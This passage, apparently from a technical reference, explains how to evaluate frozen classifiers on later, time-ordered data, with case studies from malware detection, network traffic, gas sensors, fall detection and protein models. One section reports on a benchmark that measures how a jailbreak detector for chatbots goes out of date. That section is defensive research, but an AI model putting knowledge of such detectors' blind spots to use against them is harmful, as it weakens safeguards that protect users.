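Among the original papers, MaMaDroid's reported the highest F1, up to 0.99, but on data with 86% malware. With 10% malware and a random split, Drebin and DeepDrebin perform about equally well. When they are trained on earlier data and tested on later data, Drebin is ahead for the first few months, but DeepDrebin does better over two years. Over four years they are level again. The 2018 finding that the deep network was the most robust was correct for its test period, but Kan and colleagues withdrew it as a general claim.

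The first constraint also depends on which date the evaluator uses. Both studies ordered apps by a date stored in the app's own code. Chow and colleagues point out that attackers can easily change this date, that Android's development kits released after 2016 remove it by default, and that old malware resurfaces years later. They recommend using the date an app store published the app. A simulated stream avoids this ambiguity if the experimenter stores each example's position before any reshuffling.

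Encrypted network traffic provides a more recent comparison. *SEROA*, mentioned earlier for its large drop between a random split and a split by time, tested three pretrained networks on about eleven months of traffic, sorted into five kinds of service. The time split trained on traffic from before 6 May 2021 and tested on the rest. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Network | Random, all layers trained | By time, all layers trained | Random, backbone frozen | By time, backbone frozen |
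|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 93.9% | 74.6% | 55.1% | 50.0% |
| YaTC | 89.5% | 74.9% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| NetMamba | 90.4% | 74.5% | 23.9% | 20.8% |

"Frozen" here means that the pretrained layers (the backbone) stayed fixed while the team trained a small classifier on top. In the usual sense, all four columns show frozen models. Changing the split lowers scores from about 90% to about 75%. The much lower scores of 20% to 50% come mostly from fixing the backbone, since they are nearly as low under a random split. New applications can't explain the fall to 75%, because the team kept only applications with enough traffic on both sides of the date. ET-BERT's lead of more than three points under the random split also disappears when the data is split in time order.

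### Leaks that survive a time-ordered split

Putting the training batches first keeps later examples out of the training set, but information about them can still leak in through the steps around training.

Scaling is one such step. Suppose a sensor reads between 7 and 9 for the negative class and between 11 and 13 for the positive class, and the model's boundary is at 10. Later the sensor drifts upward by 4, so every reading exceeds 10. If the classes are equally common, the frozen model now scores 50%. If the evaluator's code subtracts each batch's average before classifying, the drift cancels out and the model scores 100%. A real system could do the same if it can wait for a full batch, but then its preprocessing is adapting, and the evaluator should not describe the model as frozen. Otherwise the scaling constants have to come from the training window.

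Feature selection should also use only the training data. Kan and colleagues reduced more than two million features to 10,000 by training a linear model on the 2014 apps alone and keeping the features with the largest weights. If they had used all five years, the labels of the test apps would have influenced which features they kept.

Tuning on the test batches favours whichever setting was lucky there. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty settings, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that does best on a test batch of 1,000 examples. If the settings' errors are independent, the winner will typically score about 91.8%. The overestimate is smaller if the settings tend to fail on the same examples, as they usually do. Pendlebury and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning within the training year, fitting on the first eight months and comparing settings on the last four.

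Test messages that nearly copy training messages can reverse the ranking of two filters, so that the one that is worse on new messages scores higher. For example, filter A might be right on 99% of near-copies and 80% of new messages, while filter B is right on 90% and 84%.

| Test set | Near-copies | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 60% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Time-ordered split | 10% | 81.9% | 84.6% |

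Malware has the same problem, because it comes in families of close variants. Pendlebury and colleagues note that under cross-validation, the training set is likely to contain at least one member of every family. A time-ordered split reduces the overlap, but a campaign running at the time of the split will have copies on both sides. Whether to delete these copies depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Real campaigns continue past the training date, so deleting every copy makes the test harder than actual use. Exact repeats that come from how the data was assembled should be deleted.

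### Classes recorded at different times

Breaking the second TESSERACT constraint can make a whole benchmark meaningless. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, 2021) examined 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with an array of 72 sensors. At least 17 publications had used the data to test gas classifiers. The file names showed that the laboratory had recorded the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, while the sensors' resting signal drifted.

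The team trained a linear classifier on a random 80% of the recordings, using only the first tenth of a second of each. It named the gas correctly in 94.3% of the remaining recordings, although no gas entered the wind tunnel until 20 seconds in. The classifier was in effect recognising the recording period. Subtracting each recording's initial value, a standard correction, reduced accuracy at the start to chance. But five seconds in, still before any gas, accuracy was clearly above chance again, because the drift within a recording also differed between periods.

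With the correction, accuracy on three gases recorded close together stayed near the chance level of 33% until the release, then rose to slightly above 60%. That is probably closer to what the sensors can do, though the team also switched to sensors that may have received less gas. A positional split would not fix the problem in the full data set, because the training window would lack most of the later gases. Dennler and colleagues recommend presenting the gases in random order or, failing that, recording each gas in several blocks so that training and test can use different blocks.

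Taking malware and harmless apps from different periods can raise a detector's score, but it doesn't always. In experiments by Pendlebury and colleagues, it raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.65. In the larger data set of Kan and colleagues, a similar mismatch lowered Drebin's F1 by 0.17 and barely changed DeepDrebin's. The effect depends on whether the accidental difference between the classes is still there in the test data. Chow and colleagues showed this by taking harmless apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. Five detectors reached F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.94, but when the researchers swapped the stores in the test set, the scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.08.

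The class proportions in a simulated stream can vary with position if the experimenter generates the classes separately and joins them end to end. An easy check is to train a classifier using only each example's position in the stream. If the class proportions are meant to be constant, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the majority class.

### The same records in two orders

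The quality of a positional split depends on the order of the stream, which people often assemble themselves. Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, tested the effect of that order on 1.6 million records of network traffic from one working week, 22% of them attacks. One version of the stream was in time order. The other took one record from each day in turn, until the shorter days ran out. In both, the first 70% of records were used for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% (240,000 records) for testing.

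In the time-ordered stream, the test set is the last part of Friday, when attacks were frequent, and 68.2% of its records are attacks. In the interleaved stream, the test set has 78,000 records from Friday and 162,000 attack-free records from the other days, and 25.2% of its records are attacks. Interleaving moved 103,189 attacks out of the test set, about three-quarters of them into the training set.

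Precision changes with prevalence, as it did for the spam filter. For a detector with the same rates as that filter (90% true positives and 5% false positives), it is

- at 25% prevalence, 0.225/(0.225 + 0.0375) = 86%
- at 68% prevalence, 0.612/(0.612 + 0.016) = 97%

At the 10% prevalence of the Android studies, precision would be 67%. Prevalence alone can also reverse a ranking. A second detector with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 2% has a lower F1 than this one at 25% prevalence (0.80 against 0.88) but a higher F1 at 2% prevalence (0.52 against 0.41).

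Youssef compared two detectors that score how unusual each record is. One uses no labels and keeps updating its statistics throughout the stream, including the test period. The other, ECOD, is a standard outlier detector fitted only to harmless training records, so it needs labels to select those records. Performance is measured by average precision, which is higher when attacks are ranked above harmless records. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the proportion of records that are attacks.

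| Test records | Prevalence | Updating detector | ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time order, full test set | 68.2% | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| Interleaved, full test set | 25.2% | 0.545 | 0.419 |
| Time order, shared records only | 77.7% | 0.906 | 0.848 |
| Interleaved, shared records only | 77.7% | 0.900 | 0.845 |

On the full test sets, which classifier scores higher depends on the order of the stream. The reversal remains after adjusting for the score of a random ranking, and the confidence intervals for both leads exclude zero. Those intervals cover sampling variation within one test set, so they don't account for how the results might change with a different test set.

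The two test sets share 78,000 Friday records. On these, the updating detector wins in both versions, and its score differs by only 0.005 even though it had processed the earlier records in a different order. Youssef therefore attributes the reversal to which records were in the test set, not to the order of the earlier records. This assumes that this order matters no more for the other 162,000 records in each test set than for the shared ones, which the experiment didn't test. The shared records are also an unusual sample, because they all come from the end of one day. And the result doesn't show which property of the test records caused the reversal, since prevalence, the kinds of attack and the difficulty of the harmless traffic may all have changed together.

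The position of the cut also mattered. Youssef tried seven cuts, from 60% to 90% of the stream. With the stream in time order, ECOD led at 75%, 80% and 85%, and the updating detector led at the other four. With the stream interleaved, the updating detector led at all seven, so the ranking reversed at only three of the cuts.

ECOD also has a leak similar to the one in the scaling example. The version in PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection, recalculates its reference distributions from the training data and the batch it is scoring, so a record's score depends on the other records in the batch. When Youssef added different numbers of validation records to the batch, average precision varied between 0.755 and 0.762, even though the model and the 240,000 test records stayed the same. This variation is much smaller than the gap between the detectors, but large enough to change the result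 of a close comparison.

According to Youssef, varying a detector's history and the test records independently would settle whether that history affects its test results. With real traffic, this takes careful matching. With a generator, an experimenter can produce one set of training batches, arrange it in two orders, follow each order with the same test batches, and then repeat with a second set of test batches at a different prevalence.

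## Testing a frozen model on later batches

Once the evaluator has divided the stream, testing a frozen model takes five steps, whichever training window the evaluator has chosen.

1. Train the model and choose its settings and decision threshold using the training window only, then freeze everything that influences a prediction.
2. Score the model on the examples held back from the training period. This is the starting score.
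3. For each later batch k = 1, …, N, calculate the metric f(k) and its standard error.
4. Plot f(k) against time, with bars of two standard errors either way, a horizontal line at the starting score, and the scores of a retrained reference.
5. Report the last score, the lowest score and an average over all N batches.

### How much a single batch can show

If a model gets 10% of a 500-example batch wrong, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/500) = 1.3 percentage points, so the true error rate probably lies between 7.3% and 12.7%.

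Whether this is precise enough depends on how far accuracy falls. On the SEA streams described earlier, a switch from function 1 to function 3 adds 6 points to a perfect frozen classifier's 10% error, and a switch from function 2 to function 4 adds 3.7 points. In both cases, the difference in accuracy between one batch before the switch and one after has a standard error of about 2 points. The larger fall is nearly three standard errors, so it will usually stand out. An evaluator who requires a difference of at least two standard errors would miss the smaller fall more often than not.

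Larger batches make each score less noisy, but halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. They also make it harder to tell when a change happened. Pendlebury and colleagues leave the batch size to the evaluator, provided each batch has enough examples for a statistically meaningful score. They suggest monthly batches for a two-year test and weekly ones for a six-month test. A simulation can easily generate 20,000 held-back examples for the starting score, which removes most of the noise from that score. Even if nothing changes, about one batch score in twenty will fall more than two standard errors from the true rate, so anyone who checks every batch as it arrives needs a stricter rule.

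The standard error of 1.3 points was calculated as if the 500 examples were independent. Suppose instead that they are emails from 50 spam campaigns, with ten near-copies in each, and that the filter gets each campaign entirely right or entirely wrong. Then there are only 50 independent outcomes, and the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/50) = 4.2 points. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. The evaluator draws 50 campaigns at random with replacement, calculates the error rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these error rates estimates the standard error. Resampling single messages would give 1.3 points again.

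### What to freeze besides the weights

A model's predictions depend on more than its weights, and many of the other parts can change without anyone intending it.

| Part | How it can change after the freeze |
|---|---|
| Decision threshold | the evaluator chooses a new one for each batch |
| Probability calibration | someone refits it to later labels |
| Input scaling | the code takes averages or ranges from the current batch |
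| Feature list or vocabulary | a rebuild adds words that appeared only later |
| Stored examples | a nearest-neighbour or tabular foundation model keeps taking in recent rows |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | the network recalculates them from the current batch |

The threshold is easy to overlook because a common way of reporting results changes it automatically. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The evaluator sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless requests. Later, every score drops by 1.

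| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 1% | 75% |
| Later, original threshold | 0.04% | 37% |
| Later, new threshold chosen to flag 1% | 1% | 75% |

A paper that reports "true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate" for each batch is reporting the last row, and would show no decline. AUC wouldn't decline either, because the ranking of the requests hasn't changed. These metrics measure whether the model can still separate the classes, but the installed system, with its frozen threshold, now catches half as many harmful requests as before.

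Mistakes with batch normalisation are harder to spot. Many neural networks contain layers that subtract an average from each internal value and divide by a standard deviation. During training, these layers use the statistics of the current batch and keep a running average of them. In a frozen model, they should use the stored averages, so that the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in its batch.

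In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) found that freezing often fails in code for test-time adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a trained model to incoming data without labels. In one of their experiments, each method could adapt until it had used up a computing budget, and then had to run frozen. Many implementations delete the stored statistics at the start, so the normalization layers keep recalculating them from each batch even when the model is supposed to be frozen. The team added a switch to their own software that truly freezes the model.

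One method in the same study, AdaBN, only updates the normalisation statistics from incoming data. On deliberately corrupted photographs, it raised the average accuracy of a standard image classifier from 18.2% to 31.7%. If a supposedly frozen model updates these statistics by accident, an evaluator could overstate its accuracy on such images by 13 points. On one type of blur, however, AdaBN lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%.

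A frozen model's accuracy also depends on which statistics the evaluator freezes. With a one-second time limit, the six methods that update weights by gradient descent had to stop after at most 53 of 781 batches. Five of them fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because they had replaced the original statistics with ones based on too little data. When Sreeram and colleagues let one of the five, ETA, keep the statistics from its original training, its accuracy on brightened photographs rose from 1.6% to 66.5%.

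An evaluator can catch most of these problems by scoring a hundred examples one at a time, again mixed into different batches, and once more after the last batch of the test. The outputs should be identical apart from rounding. The intrusion detector ECOD would fail this check because its scores depended on the rest of the batch.

### Summarising the curve

With several models and many batches, people want one number per model. The malware scores quoted earlier used the area under time, which Pendlebury and colleagues introduced. For a metric f and N batches, it is

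AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

Averaging the scores of each pair of neighbouring batches, then averaging the results, gives the area. The first and last batches count half as much as the others. A model with a perfect score throughout has an area of 1.

Very different curves can have the same area:

| F1 in batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area under time | Plain average |
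|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Late collapse | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Dip and recovery | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Someone deciding whether to keep using the model in batch 6 would be content with the third curve but alarmed by the second. The area also depends on when the test stops. After three batches, the model that later collapses has the highest area (0.90) and the one that dips and recovers has the lowest (0.74). A batch of 50 examples also counts as much as a batch of 5,000, so a small, noisy batch can shift the total. The area should therefore accompany the plot, not replace it.

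Even the plot covers only one training date. Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for a cut that happens to make a model look better than it is. Rolling-origin evaluation can reveal this, but the shape of a single curve cannot.

### Why the score fell

Suppose a frozen model scores 95% in the training period and 85% on later batches. Whether it has gone out of date depends on how well a retrained reference model scores on those same batches.

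| Frozen model | Retrained reference, later batches | Fall due to harder data | Fall due to an outdated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 86% | 9 points | 1 point |
| 95% to 85% | 94% | 1 point | 9 points |

In the first case, replacing the model would recover only one point, so the team would do better to look for more informative inputs or cleaner labels. In the second case, retraining recovers almost all of the loss.

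The comparison is only fair if the reference has about as much training data as the frozen model had. If the frozen model learned from 7,000 examples and the reference from 500, the reference may reach only 86% because it is undertrained, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the low accuracy to the data. Training another model on 500 examples from the original period shows how much the smaller sample lowers accuracy. The reference also needs test examples that it wasn't trained on. With real data, this means using part of the later period for training, but a generator can produce more examples of the new concept.

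A retrained reference can't show why the data became harder to classify. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If a faulty database join replaces many activity counts with zero, recorded activity also falls, but subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The change in listening may call for retraining, while the faulty join may need repair. A model retrained on the damaged records would also do badly, because the information is missing. The evaluator would then attribute the drop in performance to harder data, although fixing the join would reverse it.

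Labels don't settle this, but without them the confusion is worse. Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and tried two standard ways of estimating a model's F1 when no current labels are available. These are the average errors of the estimates:

| Simulated change | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
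| Faulty join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, while optimal transport assumes that only the records of it have changed. Each method works well when its assumption is correct but does worse than no adjustment when it isn't. On a simulated stream, the experimenter can avoid relying on either assumption by keeping an undamaged copy of the later inputs and scoring the frozen model on both versions. The difference between the two scores is the part of the drop in score that repairing the inputs would recover.

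### A misuse detector that went out of date

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests a frozen detector of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get a chatbot past its safety training. Providers don't share their traffic, so the team assembled a stream covering February to December 2023 from three sources.

| Source | Items | Date of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Archived copies of a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them | about 3,000 draws from 76 templates | a simulated day of use |
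| Posts on internet forums, checked and relabelled | about 900 | the date of the post |
| Logged conversations with a public chatbot | 19,650 harmless requests | the date of the conversation |

To simulate use, the team estimated each template's daily votes from 188 archived copies of the site. A template entered the stream on the day its votes peaked. The program then drew ten jailbreaks per day, each with an equal chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. Novices pick templates in proportion to their total votes, and experienced users pick them in proportion to how fast their votes are rising. The harmless requests are real traffic, but most of the jailbreaks simulate what people might have sent.

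The detector, a language model with three billion parameters, was trained on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label of a given request never changes, so this is input drift rather than concept drift, as this reference defines them.

They also provide a reference model retrained every week on all the data up to that point. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at two false positive rates.

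| Detector | Whole test, 1% false positives | Whole test, 0.1% false positives | Last month, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

For the last month, the retrained detector used its own predictions as labels, which had worked as well as true labels over the whole test. The later jailbreaks were evidently no harder to detect for a model trained on recent ones, so nearly all of the decline came from the frozen detector going out of date. The retrained detector also had more training data, but that probably explains little of the gap, because the frozen detector caught 99.8% at the start with only one month's data.

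The team also compared this detector with a smaller language model and with a version that trained only the final classification layer, all at a 1% false positive rate. With weekly retraining on true labels, all three caught between 99.7% and 99.9% of positives. When frozen, this detector caught 98.0%, the smaller model 93.5% and the final-layer version 96.4%. The three therefore differed mainly in how quickly they went out of date.

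The exact numbers are less certain than the trend. The stream has roughly 2,000 harmless requests per month, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about two errors a month. With two errors in 2,000 requests, the true rate is probably between 0.01% and 0.36%. One more error or one fewer would change the measured rate by half. All nine test months together would give about 18 errors, which is better but still not many. If the evaluator also uses those few misclassified requests to choose the threshold, the share of jailbreaks caught is uncertain too.

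There are about 390 jailbreaks per month, so a miss rate of 5.5% means about 21 misses. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but this is too small because many items share a template. If the detector fails on a template that is common that month, it may miss a dozen items at once. Resampling whole templates would give a more realistic interval.

The frozen detector's results also vary between training runs. Over ten repeats with different random seeds, its average of 95.8% had a confidence interval of ±2.0 points, compared with ±0.03 for the detector retrained on true labels. The team ran its other experiments, including the last-month comparison, only once. The rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% is large enough that the detector almost certainly got worse, but another seed could have produced a noticeably different final figure.

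### A protein model that held up

A frozen model can perform almost as well on later data as on earlier data. In *RegimeFormer*, Ma, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts how replacing one amino acid changes what a protein does. They fixed its weights, thresholds and calibration, then compared its predictions with laboratory measurements released after a cut-off date. They used the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.591 on the earlier measurements and 0.585 on the later ones.

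The team had decided in advance that a fall of up to 0.05 would be acceptable. The measured change was −0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.007. The lower end of the interval, a fall of 0.020, is well inside the margin, so the model passed. This is a stronger result than finding "no significant fall". A very small test might have given an interval from −0.15 to 0.14, which also includes zero but would not rule out a serious decline.

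The margin has to be chosen first because the conclusion depends on it. With a margin of 0.01, the same data would have been inconclusive. Ma and colleagues also computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole proteins or whole assays (sets of measurements from one experiment), since thousands of measurements on one protein are far from independent. The result applies to the average, and the model did better or worse than before on individual assays.

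The protein model may have kept its performance over time because a mutation's effect doesn't depend on when a laboratory publishes it, and nobody designs proteins to get past the model. The jailbreak detector may have declined because people who write jailbreaks look for ones that still work. The passage of time was also a fairly mild test for the protein model. It kept only about 62% of its usual performance on protein families missing from its training data, and about 38% on proteins with less than 30% similarity to any it was trained on. Its flat curve shows that the later measurements resembled the earlier ones in the ways that mattered, but doesn't show that the model would cope with a larger change.

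### Counting windows or counting events

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one error. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) show in *costream* how much this matters for fall detectors, which monitor a motion sensor and call for help when the wearer falls. Their data are 145 real falls by 41 people, with each fall in the middle of a 20-minute recording. The classifiers label short windows of the signal, and the team scored the same trained classifiers in two ways.

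- Per window: take one window around each known fall and a sample of windows from the rest of the recording, and count every mistake.
- Per event: run the classifier over the whole recording, merge alarms less than 60 seconds apart into one, and count an alarm as correct if it overlaps the period from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

| Classifier | F1 per window (rank) | F1 per event (rank) | False windows per false alarm |
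|---|---|---|---|
| QUANT | 0.822 (1) | 0.811 (1) | 1.1 |
| ExtraTrees | 0.683 (2) | 0.668 (3) | 1.4 |
| MiniRocket | 0.682 (3) | 0.739 (2) | 2.9 |
| Catch22 | 0.541 (4) | 0.563 (5) | 1.3 |
| ResNet | 0.527 (5) | 0.638 (4) | 6.1 |

Aderinola and colleagues advise comparing only the ranks, because the two F1 columns count different things. QUANT is the best overall in both, but the averages cover 20 configurations (four window lengths, each with five divisions of the participants), and in six of these the two scoring methods had different winners. The last column largely explains why. When ResNet raises a false alarm, it typically misjudges about six windows in a row, which per-window scoring counts as six errors and per-event scoring counts as one.

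F1 also depends on the details of the event rule. When the team also accepted alarms that began longer before the impact, F1 rose in 12 of 100 cases, by up to 0.065, which is nearly as large as the gap between ExtraTrees and MiniRocket. Long bursts of false alarms occurred mainly with 30- and 60-second windows. The team then tested each classifier on nine further participants, using the window length that had worked best for it. The two F1 scores differed by less than 0.04, but that group had only 21 falls, so a single fall changes the true positive rate by almost 5 percentage points.

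The same effect can make a detector appear to get worse over time, although these recordings don't test for drift. Suppose a detector finds ten falls and raises ten false alarms in every batch. Each detected fall takes up one window, but each false alarm lasts one window in early batches and six in later ones. Precision per window then drops from 10/20 = 50% to 10/70 = 14%, while precision per event stays at 50%.

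For a nurse who has to respond, the number of alarms matters more than their length, and the most useful figure may be false alarms per hour. The evaluator can measure this only by running the detector over continuous recordings. At its default threshold, QUANT detected 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms per hour. At a much lower threshold, it detected 94% but raised 3.4 false alarms per hour.

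## What goes wrong when the model is trained on the early batches

Many evaluators train the frozen model on the first batches of the stream, because those are usually the first to have labels. But the start of a stream is often unlike the rest of it. The test then measures both the peculiarities of those batches and the classifier's ability to withstand change, and the two are hard to tell apart.

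### An untypical first concept

Suppose a stream has ten equal batches and two yes-or-no features. Feature A matches the label 80% of the time throughout. Feature B matches it 95% of the time in batches 1 to 3 and 70% from batch 4 on. The learner predicts using only the feature that matches the label more often in its training data.

If the learner trains only on batch 1, it picks feature B. It then scores 95% on batches 2 and 3 and 70% on the other seven, which averages (2 × 95 + 7 × 70)/9 = 75.6%. Feature A would have scored 80%. The learner still picks B even if it trains on batches 1 to 7, because B's average over them is (3 × 95 + 4 × 70)/7 = 80.7%. Adding batch 8 lowers B's average to 79.4%, and the learner switches to A.

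Four evaluators could test this learner on this stream and disagree:

| Trained on | Tested on | Starting score | Test score | What the evaluator would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 2 and 3 | 95% | 95% | it holds up perfectly |
| Batch 1 | 2 to 10 | 95% | 75.6% | it loses 19 points and needs frequent retraining |
| Batches 1 to 7 | 8 to 10 | 80.7% | 70% | it loses 11 points, even with plenty of data |
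| Batches 1 to 8 | 9 and 10 | 80% | 80% | it does not lose anything |

Each evaluator measures the tested model correctly but is wrong to generalise the result to the learner. Comparisons with other classifiers are just as unstable. Compared with one that always uses A, the learner is 15 points ahead in the first test, 4 behind in the second, 10 behind in the third and level in the fourth.

A model retrained on any batch after the third picks A and scores 80%, which gives a reference for the frozen model. When the frozen model falls from 95% to 70%, 15 of the 25 points lost are due to harder data and 10 to an outdated model.

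A result that changes a lot when the window moves or grows by one batch is a warning sign. Rolling-origin evaluation with a fixed window length is the remedy. With three-batch windows, the learner picks A as soon as the window covers batches 3 to 5, where B averages 78.3%.

In a simulation, the experimenter should also vary the order of the concepts between runs. If this stream ran backwards, B would agree with the label 70% of the time for seven batches and 95% for the last three. A learner trained on the first batch would pick A and score a steady 80%, so it would seem unaffected by drift, even though a retrained model would score 95% at the end.

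### Temporal luck in malware detection

Chow and colleagues measured how much the choice of training year matters on real data. They trained five Android malware detectors on one calendar year, tested them on the next, and then moved both years forward. Besides Drebin and DeepDrebin, they used MalScan (a random forest that looks at how connected each function is in an app's call graph), Ramda (a network combined with an autoencoder) and HCC (a network trained to keep malware families apart). These are the results on a data set called Transcendent, measured by the area under time for F1 over the 12 test months:

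| Detector | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Ramda | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

MalScan is far behind Drebin on the first three splits and ahead on the fourth. A team would have recommended MalScan if it happened to train on 2017, but not if it trained on any earlier year. The ranking also reversed on the other data set, APIGraph, where Ramda beat MalScan by 0.08 to 0.16 on the first three splits, then lost by 0.59 to 0.87.

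Chow and colleagues propose the average area under time, which is the mean and standard deviation of the area over all the splits. With training windows of n months and test windows at least as long, the number of splits is (total months − test months)/n, rounded down. Five years of data and 12-month windows give (60 − 12)/12 = 4 splits. On Transcendent, Drebin and HCC tie for the best result, with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Chow and colleagues also reviewed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware data sets, only seven of which had been evaluated on more than one split in time.

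The average is better than a single split, but four scores give only a rough standard deviation. The published standard deviations also divide by four instead of the usual three, which makes them smaller. MalScan's would be 0.19 with the usual formula. A bad year such as 2017 hurts most detectors at once, so when two detectors are close, it is better to subtract their scores within each split than to compare them using their separate standard deviations. Drebin's leads over DeepDrebin are 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 and −0.02, which average about 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.02, so the data don't show which is better.

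The mean also ignores the order of the splits. MalScan's best year is its latest, and a team about to deploy it would want to know whether that was luck or a lasting change. The amount of training data is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. Transcendent's monthly sample sizes became constant only in 2017, so only the last split's model trained on the constant quota. But MalScan made a similar jump on APIGraph, from 0.66 to 0.87, and that data set nominally took the same number of apps every month.

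### The gas sensor data and the batch-1 custom

Training on the first batch has become a standard protocol in research on electronic noses. The data come from *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012), for which Vergara, Vembu and colleagues exposed one array of 16 sensors to six gases over three years. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) divides the 13,910 measurements, each with 128 features, into ten batches in time order.

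Evaluators commonly train on batch 1 and test on the other nine, though some train on the first two batches. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) uses the first two and attributes this approach to Vergara and colleagues. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024) explains that labels are typically obtained at the start.

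*Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2015) reports results for a support vector machine (SVM) under two protocols. One always trains the SVM on batch 1, and the other trains it on the batch just before the test batch. An SVM classifies each new example by comparing it with stored training examples.

| Test batch | Months | Measurements | Of these, toluene | Trained on batch 1 | Trained on the preceding batch |
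|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 5 | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 0 | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 14, 15 | 161 | 0 | 50.9% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 0 | 18.3% | 56.4% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 467 | 28.3% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 568 | 28.8% | 83.5% |
| 8 | 22, 23 | 294 | 18 | 20.1% | 91.8% |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 101 | 34.3% | 63.0% |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 600 | 34.5% | 22.6% |
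| Average of batches | | | | 38.9% | 68.0% |

If every measurement counts equally, instead of every batch, the averages are 38% and 59%. The gap shrinks from 29 points to 21, mainly because batch 10 is large and goes against the trend.

The later batches were not much harder in themselves. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists cross-validated accuracies of 98.9% to 100% within each of the first nine batches. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from shuffled data and the best of many settings. Even so, most of the loss must come from training on data from another period.

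The protocol also changes how useful a correction for drift appears to be. Zhang and Zhang include an SVM with a geodesic flow kernel, a method for adapting a classifier to data from a different source. The kernel raises average accuracy from 38.9% to 63.8% when the SVM is trained on batch 1, but only from 68.0% to 68.6% when it is trained on the preceding batch. Manifold regularisation, which also learns from unlabelled examples, beats the plain SVM by 15 points under the first protocol and loses to it by 20 under the second.

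Newer training data isn't always better. The SVM does worse on batch 10 when trained on batch 9 than when trained on batch 1. Batch 10 begins six months after batch 9 ends, while batches 7 and 8 are from consecutive months, so the age of the preceding batch varies widely. Months are therefore a better axis for plotting results than batch numbers.

*Sensor-Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation* (2026) criticises earlier studies that used this benchmark because they often reported accuracy from a single run and trained on only one preceding batch, whereas a real team would train on all the data it had so far. It keeps the batch-1 protocol as a model of laboratory calibration followed by deployment, and adds a second protocol that trains on all earlier batches. It also warns that the data cannot separate the effects of sensor ageing from those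 of changes in temperature or humidity.

### Too few examples

Batch 1 has 445 measurements, about 3% of the data, and one of the gases appears only 30 times. That is enough for the SVM to classify about 440 of the 445 correctly in cross-validation, but it may be too little to learn which of the 128 features will still be informative when the sensors have changed.

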